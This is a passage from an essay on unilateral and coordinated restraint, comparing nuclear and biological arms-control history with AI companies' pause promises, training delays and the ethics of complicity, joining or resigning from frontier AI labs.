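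President Nixon went further in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, regardless of what other countries did. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the convention had no provision for inspections that could have proved otherwise. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme before he moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

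Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium had the opposite problem, since the United States believed it but did not want to match it. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration wanted to test new weapons and carried out more than 20 explosions during the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Gorbachev still gained something by letting American scientists set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site in 1986, which helped to show that each side could check on the other.

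Going first worked best in 1963, when the other side already wanted much the same thing. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and people in many countries feared fallout. Kennedy's pledge resolved something like the assurance game described earlier. When Gorbachev made his pledge in 1985, Reagan's government preferred to keep testing whatever he did.

Kennedy also chose to stop something that other countries could detect from far away. Explosions in the atmosphere leave traces, but a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine plant. Kennedy had a treaty within weeks, whereas the earlier moratorium depended for three years on statements that any party could withdraw. These four cases suggest that a lone builder's example is most useful when rivals already nearly want to stop and can verify that the builder has stopped. But four cases can't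 prove a rule, and Khrushchev might have signed without the speech.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons shows that restraint can be right even when a rival cheats. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. America was arguably no less safe without them. An AI company usually cannot give up its best model with so little loss, because that model is its main product.

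Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to the biological case.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy came close to a promise of unilateral restraint. Under the policy, the company would pause if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that weren't ready, but only until they were ready.

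Anthropic (2026) reports mixed results from its promise. The promise pushed its staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025. California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish comparable plans. But the company's tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and the next level of safeguards looked impossible for a company to achieve alone.

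The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral promise. The company argued in it that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study safety properly. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (Landymore, *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*). He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

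What remains is conditional cooperation in writing. Anthropic says it will delay development as needed in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

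Neither situation is likely. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either condition holds. It can rewrite the conditions with its board's approval, and by July it had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times.

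The fullest defence of the change is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky led the work on the change at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without a pause that might last years. He doubted that such a pause would persuade anyone. Nine months after turning on its stricter safeguards, and after a large trial, the company could no longer rule out a high risk but still could not show that there was one. He thought stopping on such evidence would mostly look like "crying wolf". He allowed that pausing alone to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, if the evidence and the political conditions were right.

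This is a serious objection to the hope that others will follow. Kennedy did not have to convince Khrushchev that nuclear explosions were dangerous. But the objection is much weaker against someone who thinks building is wrong until the builder can show the risk is low. On that view, being unable to rule out a disaster is already a reason to stop, even if the pause persuades nobody.

Landymore called Anthropic's reasoning a spurious justification. He argued that the company's inability to control its competitors is no reason to stop leading by example, because political climates change. He also pointed out that on the day of the announcement, the US defence secretary gave Amodei an ultimatum to relax Anthropic's limits on military use or lose its work for the Pentagon. The timing is poor evidence that the ultimatum prompted the change, since Karnofsky says he had pushed for the change for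 about a year, and the ultimatum concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than pauses.

Another reply questions the claim about careless rivals. *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay from Anthropic's research institute, warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A critic quoted that warning and asked which developers the company meant. If it meant OpenAI and Google, a short pause by Anthropic would give the lead to companies whose heads have also called for a slower pace. If it meant developers far behind the frontier, they could not set the pace for some time.

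Hobbes's rule that only a new fear can cancel a promise also counts against Anthropic, which knew in 2023 that its rivals might not stop. Karnofsky agrees that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery. He says the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws. The unclear test results do count as something new. He also points out that the policy always let Anthropic revise it, though he accepts that the company is partly to blame for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

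The change also removed a warning. When METR first proposed such policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, it suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if its rivals were racing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone that language down. Anthropic does promise regular public reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. These reports may be more informative than a single declaration, but a government would find them easier to ignore.

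### Steps between racing and stopping

Anthropic's earliest restraint shows why Osgood insisted on announcing each step. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that, just before ChatGPT appeared, the company held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. Anthropic may have given up the attention and customers that ChatGPT won. But it had not publicly offered the delay as a step for others to match, and OpenAI started the race anyway.

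Anthropic has acted more openly since September 2026, when it promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Six METR employees moved into its offices the following month (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders must look on the public's behalf. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company, and METR will publish its results.

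The main drawback is that outsiders learn the company's secrets and may criticise it in public. Anthropic limits this drawback by keeping the right to remove sensitive information from what the outsiders publish. METR can say when Anthropic has done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing evidence. The evaluators make restraint easier to verify, but they have no power to block a model.

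The delays were a bigger sacrifice. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it improved monitoring. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival.

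Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no accident forced this delay. By contrast, OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer followed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Anthropic's delay is smaller than it sounds, though, because its smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected this work to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

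Moving staff to other work may slow Anthropic for longer than delaying a release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the business, but the rise doesn't show that the delay cost nothing, because rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had spread over the same weekend and may have affected the price.

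The 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor is the most modest of these steps. Amodei has called it an experiment, and it gives researchers some time to study a model before they rely on it.

Osgood would probably have approved of the small scale and the publicity, but he would have wanted Anthropic to invite its rivals to reciprocate on specific terms. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the training delay if its own safety work was not far enough along by January. It could also offer to wait another six weeks if OpenAI and Google each delayed their next models by as much, and to let METR's staff confirm that the training had not begun.

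## Complicity and the choice to work there or resign

An engineer at Anthropic can't delay the next model alone, but can decide whether to help build it. Some who stay share the critics' fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Employees who share these fears can be accused of complicity, which means responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that others commit or that a group commits together. The accusation holds only if building the model is wrong. We can assume for now that it is, because it exposes people to a grave risk of death without their agreement.

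### Two accounts of complicity

In February 1945 Allied bombers caused a firestorm in Dresden that killed tens of thousands of civilians. The philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the raid to show how a group can do something terrible while each member can truthfully say they made no difference. In his example, as described in the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 men flew in 1,000 planes, and just as many people would have died with 999 planes.

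Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, still counts everyone who took part as implicated, because each intended to do his share of a joint act. If one friend brings wine to a picnic and another brings cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", and the airmen can say "we bombed Dresden" in the same sense. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes Kutz's principle that people answer for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make". So the replacement argument is no defence against this charge, even when it is true. But answering for a joint wrong needn't mean taking the blame for all of it. The blog post suggests that nobody should accuse an individual airman of homicide, though he owes regret and self-scrutiny that someone who stayed at home in Iowa does not.

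Kutz expects people to avoid the charge of complicity by describing their jobs narrowly. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Another is Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory does research for the US Defense Department that will probably lead to weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she must intend to contribute to it.

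Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on Miriam's state of mind, since some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she works for. Her main case is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted corruption in the concentration camps while holding his office under the SS's own principles. An AI company is nothing like the SS, but the test is useful for someone who says they only work on safety. That description is fair if the company would hold a model back because of their findings, but if it uses the findings only to get the model released, they are working on the product.

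Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin start from a narrower definition. In their summary *On complicity and compromise* (2017), complicity is a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits, and the contribution must at least have been capable of helping to cause it. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, grade the helper's blame by how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes this as a formula:

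blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether a person acted freely and knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has zero responsibility and so no blame. Someone who hates the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame, because the first half of the formula doesn't depend on purpose.

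Multiplying the badness of a wrong by a person's contribution to it matters a great deal for AI. Suppose two people are fully responsible and share none of the wrongdoer's purpose. One contributes half of a wrong whose badness is 10, so their blame is 5. The other contributes 1% of a wrong whose badness is 1,000, so their blame is 10. If the wrong is risking everyone's life, even a junior employee's small share could be serious.

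Complicity can still be the right choice. Lepora and Goodin wrote that it "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", and the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* gives their example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. In a war zone, a soldier once asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when he raped. She said yes, because his victims would at least be spared infection and pregnancy. On their view, her answer was a pro tanto wrong but a justified one, so the helper still has to admit that there is something to justify. The reviewer notes that some readers will find this approach too consequentialist.

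### Who is an accomplice

Kutz's engineer and Miriam both work on somebody else's project, but a founder starts the project. Lepora and Goodin call someone who plans and carries out a wrong a "principal", and people who do so together "co-principals". They hold each one fully responsible. A founder who raises the money, sets the goal and approves the training of a dangerous model is a principal in the risk it creates, so calling them complicit understates their part. Founders are accomplices only in what other companies do, for instance if their success makes rivals hurry. Rivals who share no plan are not co-principals in each other's models, though their separate acts may belong to what Parfit described as a set of acts that together cause harm.

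Some founders say the race leaves them no choice. Lepora and Goodin discuss a case in which Sam makes Jim kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Founders can't easily claim Jim's excuse, since nobody forced them to enter the race and nobody is threatening to kill their families if they leave. They may answer that the world would be in more danger if they left. That is the worse-actor argument again, and it justifies choosing to stay rather than excusing someone who was forced to.

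A capabilities researcher, who works on making models more powerful, is in the position of Kutz's engineer but is better informed. The researcher works voluntarily, knows what the product is for and usually wants it to succeed. Being replaceable reduces the researcher's contribution but doesn't eliminate it. Lepora and Goodin count a backup assassin as a contributor because the first assassin might have missed. Closeness to the harm also matters. The essay on their formula treats a researcher who improves facial recognition as a contributor to later abuses, but treats consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime as co-principals. By the same reasoning, the person who runs the training of a dangerous model is closer to being a principal than an academic whose published method it uses.

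The two accounts disagree most about the safety researcher. For Kutz, someone who makes models safer at a company that is racing takes part in the race, much as Miriam takes part in weapons research. On Lepora and Goodin's scale, the same person may deserve little or no blame, because they are trying to reduce the danger and may succeed. But safety work can also contribute to the danger by making a model fit to sell or improving the company's reputation. Lepora and Goodin's *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011) examines a similar problem that aid agencies faced after the 1994 genocide. The killers ran some of the camps and used the refugees as human shields, so agencies that fed the refugees also sustained the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps, while other agencies stayed.

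Investors contribute money, and early backers, who pay for computers when few others will, may contribute more than most employees. Someone who buys shares from another shareholder gives the company nothing directly, though demand for the shares makes it easier for the company to raise money later. According to the post on Kutz, shareholders in a company whose negligence kills people are morally involved even if they had no reason to know about it. Lepora and Goodin would excuse an investor who couldn't have known. Investors in frontier developers can hardly use that excuse, because the developers' leaders have publicly warned of extinction.

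### Risk imposed on people who never agreed

A strict right not to be put at risk would forbid even driving through a town. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid this result. One is to say that a risk violates people's rights only above some threshold. The other is to let the right be overridden, usually on the condition that the people put at risk are compensated. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that a threshold is hard to defend, because even stealing a penny violates someone's rights, and people who believe in rights don't normally overlook small violations.

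The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes requiring everyone's consent as unworkable, since any resident could then veto a neighbour's car. It suggests that each person has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right gives way when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits them. For example, drivers endanger other people and are endangered by them, and nearly everyone benefits from having roads.

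Frontier AI does badly on most of these conditions. Its customers have agreed to use it, but most of the people who might die haven't agreed to the risk. The risk isn't mutual either, because a farmer in Bolivia can't expose Anthropic to anything comparable. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often think compensation helps make risky but useful activities permissible. A company could compensate the victims of a cyberattack, but nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction.

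Defenders can answer that the people at risk stand to gain enormously. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence able to reverse ageing would raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

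which is true for any *x* below about 97%. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers one with risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

The 97% limit depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research to lower the risk, the best choice in his model is often to wait if the initial risk is high, typically for less than ten years. His argument therefore counts against a permanent ban but can support pacing.

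The surgery comparison also raises a problem for builders, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent however good the odds are. Some people would refuse to accept a 20% chance of dying next year for a good chance of living for centuries, and no company has given them a way to refuse. Bostrom's calculation is about whether launching would be in people's interests, so it doesn't settle who may decide for them.

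A fair public procedure might settle whether the technology should be built. Governments make decisions about nuclear power stations and wars on behalf of citizens who object, and most people accept this where they can vote the government out. Laws like those Amodei and Altman have proposed would give the public some say in the decision, although only in the countries that passed them. Until such laws exist, a builder who asks for them is still deciding for everybody else.

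Defenders also answer that a careful builder reduces the danger people would face anyway. In the earlier worked example, a careful company's entry cuts the risk without coordination from 20% to 18%, though the company itself now accounts for nearly 5 of the 18 points. Someone who cares only about results would count this as a gain of 2 points. The company is still a new source of danger, which matters to someone who thinks people have a right not to be endangered, but even that person may accept it if the people exposed would have agreed to the exchange. They probably would, since each of them is less likely to die. This is a good reply to the objection about consent if the total risk does fall.

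### Why Carlsmith joined

Probably few people have joined an AI company with a bleaker public account of it than the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the charitable funder where he had studied AI risk for almost seven years, and that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He wrote that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. He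 didn't think the benefits, such as better medicine, currently justified the risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it instead.

He joined anyway because he thought his work there might do more good than anything else he could do. He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world overall, but said this was not "a decisive crux" for him. He reasoned that an employee by default strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, so working for a harmful organisation usually does harm, but that a particular job there can still do good. He said he had a reasonably strong intuition, for example, that Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, were right to be there.

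Carlsmith's choice therefore depends on the premise that a person may work for a dangerous project if their own part makes it less dangerous. Lepora and Goodin could accept this, but Kutz would still hold him accountable for what the company does. Carlsmith saw that good results might not make the work permissible, but he relied on intuitions about people he knows. Those intuitions are weak support, because people find it hard to judge that their friends are doing wrong.

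One reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and thought Carlsmith should have considered working toward an international treaty. The comment is unfair in one respect, because Carlsmith wrote that limits on AI development were extremely important and that he supported them, but thought safety research was also needed. But the reader was right that the alternatives matter most, and Carlsmith chose not to explain how he had compared them.

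He was more open about how the job might change him. He arranged to write freely about AI, needing the company's approval only when he wrote about his work there. He said that losing this freedom would give him a strong reason to leave, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to.

### Why Coxon and Benton left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In his public statement, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

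Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but expected the pressure to make it do so. He also thought that the company's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh made a similar argument two months later.

His decision depends on whether there is a realistic alternative to racing. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at top speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better course was available. He didn't have that confidence, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement among American companies more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Someone who saw no prospect of any agreement could accept the rest of his argument and still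 decide to stay.

Carlsmith and Coxon might both have chosen correctly, even though one joined and the other left, because the same beliefs about AI can count in favour of one job at a company and against another. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he couldn't say, as Carlsmith could, that his own work helped counter the danger. He was more like George the chemist, except that he had far better prospects elsewhere.

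Joe Benton's case is harder, because he left a safety job. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that his colleagues felt they were in a bind, since less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they carried on. He joined METR, the evaluator that later sent staff into Anthropic.

Benton thought that even holding AI progress at its current speed could be a win, and that the technical means could be built. Political will was missing, as was legal cover for companies that agreed to hold back together. He doubted that the will would appear while nobody outside the companies could see what they were doing, since one of them could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. His move therefore depends on the premise that visibility is the main obstacle and that he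 could do more about it from outside. That premise is plausible but incomplete, because the public learned a great deal about the attack on Hugging Face, and two months later the companies still had no binding agreement.

### What departures have changed

Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reported that after Coxon resigned, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had called for AI regulation before, so the resignation probably gave him an occasion to act more than it changed his views.

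Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slower pace. The resignation may not have prompted his call, since Amodei named other reasons, more than a thousand employees had signed the July statement, and Pachocki had published his own call two days before Coxon resigned. The companies kept building. On the day Coxon left, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model in late August, according to Nolan.

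Earlier departures had clearer effects, not all of them welcome. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. In 2018 about a dozen Google employees resigned and several thousand signed a letter over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but the project continued with other contractors. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI changed the industry most, but it also added a competitor to the race.

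These cases suggest that resignations work best when they target something the company can easily give up, such as a contract clause or one customer. Slowing down is a much larger sacrifice. A resignation can still provide information, which is most convincing when others confirm it. Hubinger and another team leader, Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said while keeping their jobs. Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Coxon could speak without having to please an employer, while Hubinger and Marks still saw the research every day.

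Influence from inside is the hardest to measure, because companies keep most of their decisions secret. Insiders probably helped to bring about Anthropic's recent delays. But insiders can help to loosen restraints as well as create them. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of pause promises and later helped to remove Anthropic's. Carlsmith was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing good things that would cripple its business.

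Outside evaluators can publish what employees usually can't. METR, for example, published an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, a figure no departing employee had made public. But evaluators depend on the company for access, and it can redact what they publish. They also need people who understand the work, so some of the best evaluators will be former employees like Benton, whose departures weaken the companies' own safety teams.

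For a capabilities researcher who shares these fears, the case for leaving is fairly strong, since staying speeds up development and most of what they know would be just as useful to an evaluator. A safety researcher has more reason to stay while the company acts on their findings. Leaving gets harder with time, as colleagues become friends and shares become valuable. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest. But Mills notes that he still owned shares in OpenAI, so by Kutz's standard he had not entirely left the race.

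Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and a reader asked him what conditions would make that a good idea. His post gives none. An employee could write such conditions down before starting the job, when they would lose little by resigning, and give a copy to someone outside the company.

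## Nuclear scientists who built weapons they wanted limited

James Franck, a physicist who had left Germany when the Nazis came to power, set a condition when he joined the American atomic bomb project in 1942. If the bomb was nearly ready and no other country had one, he could give his views on its use to someone at the top of the government. Both were true by the spring of 1945. That June, Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory finished the Franck report. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control of atomic weapons, and they proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but was unable to see the secretary of war. Days later, four physicists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, wrote that they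 could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

Franck's condition got him a partial hearing but no control over a weapon he had already helped to build. Many of his colleagues had joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. AI developers who say they build only because others will give a similar reason. The physicists' case is useful to study because their reason stopped applying while they were still working on the bomb.

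### When the fear of a German bomb lapsed

Leo Szilard did more than almost anyone to start the project. In 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about German research. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, both men thought that only the danger of a Nazi bomb made the American one necessary. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and by July Szilard was circulating a petition against the bomb's use. In his cover letter to an early version, he wrote that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting Nazi crimes, and that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence.

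In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 co-signers wrote that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on America. They asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh his moral responsibilities even then. They did not ask the government to stop making bombs, or even to rule out using them. Nine days later the Allies published terms at Potsdam, and Japan's government dismissed them. The terms did not mention the bomb or specify whether the emperor could stay, but Truman could have claimed that he had done most of what the signers wanted. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page *Szilard Petition*, neither he nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

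The signers were also a minority. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that July, only 13% opposed any military use of the bomb in that war. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by having one themselves and threatening to retaliate. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces a passage in which Rotblat wrote that he never envisaged using the bomb, even against the Germans. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he was already unhappy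 about the work but stayed for some months more because he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. Once he learned, late in 1944, that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The science adviser John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

In a 1985 essay, part of which the museum has published as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat described why the others stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. Colleagues wanted to know whether their predictions were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Some put off the debate until the end of the war because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.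 Rotblat thought that all of these people had a social conscience, but that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

When Joseph Rotblat said he was leaving the Manhattan Project, security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons. They had also compiled a file accusing him of spying, but he refuted the accusations. He agreed to tell people that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure is therefore incomplete evidence of whether resigning can lead colleagues to reconsider their own work, because his colleagues were not told why he objected.

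Someone whose original reason for building no longer holds may have found a good new one. Ending the war with Japan sooner was a serious reason that might have justified starting the project. Curiosity was a poor reason to continue because it could not have justified starting. The scientists who wanted to wait for the test were also postponing the question until their own work could no longer affect the answer. Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

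### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, responded by asking for a "quantum jump". He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", with an effort as large as the wartime one if necessary. Edward Teller, who had promoted the idea since 1942, campaigned for it with Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez of Berkeley.

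An atomic bomb splits heavy atomic nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and adding fuel makes the explosion larger, with no known limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, worked out the effects of a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of the power, so it would increase from one mile to ten. The radius of fatal burns grows with the square root, so it would increase from less than a mile to 20 miles or more.

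The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to start an all-out programme. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of them would endorse such an effort. But in the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for urgent studies of how to produce more material for atomic bombs, and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

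The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They wrote in an annex to the report that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and "should never be produced". They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used such a weapon, America's atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They also argued that the United States could set an example and limit "the totality of war" by holding back.

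Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex, in which they called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the president tell the world it was wrong to start such a programme, and at the same time invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a test would very probably be detected.

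The six proposed unilateral restraint, while Fermi and Rabi proposed coordinated restraint. Coordinated restraint had a practical advantage that AI agreements lack. Bethe later pointed out that nobody could trust a design this complicated without testing it, and that such a large explosion would be impossible to hide. A country that cheated could still have gained a head start through secret research, but it could not have had a reliable weapon without a test that others would detect.

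Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, found gaps in both positions. Fermi and Rabi implied that America would need the Super if the Soviet Union built one, but they didn't explain why atomic bombs, which they thought adequate for retaliation, wouldn't be enough. The members also didn't explain why most of them had supported slow work on the weapon since 1947. On October 21 Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Nine days later he signed the majority's annex, and he later gave Conant much of the credit for changing his mind. According to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said under questioning in 1954 that the committee's opposition could not have been "unqualified and permanent", which is hard to reconcile with the word "never" in the annex.

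Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the moral argument by asking how one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles differed from 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. The question was awkward for people who wanted more atomic bombs. Lee DuBridge, one of the six, answered that one could oppose the Super without calling the atomic bomb moral. If America's moral position was already bad, he asked, "why not make it better rather than worse?"

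DuBridge also doubted that the Super was worth the resources it would require. A bomb 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb would destroy about 100 times the area, but 30 atomic bombs could probably do the same job on any real target. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could produce eight atomic bombs. With other costs included, he thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

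### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against the Super, but the weapon's supporters had better access to the president. The military chiefs told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have it. Strauss wrote to him that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give it up on moral grounds. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whom Truman trusted, listened to Oppenheimer and then asked a colleague how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". Acheson's question is a good objection to the majority's plan, but a much weaker one to the position of Fermi and Rabi, who wanted the Soviet Union to make the same pledge.

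On January 31, 1950, Acheson and two other officials took their recommendation to Truman, who approved it in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He had already forbidden officials and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public.

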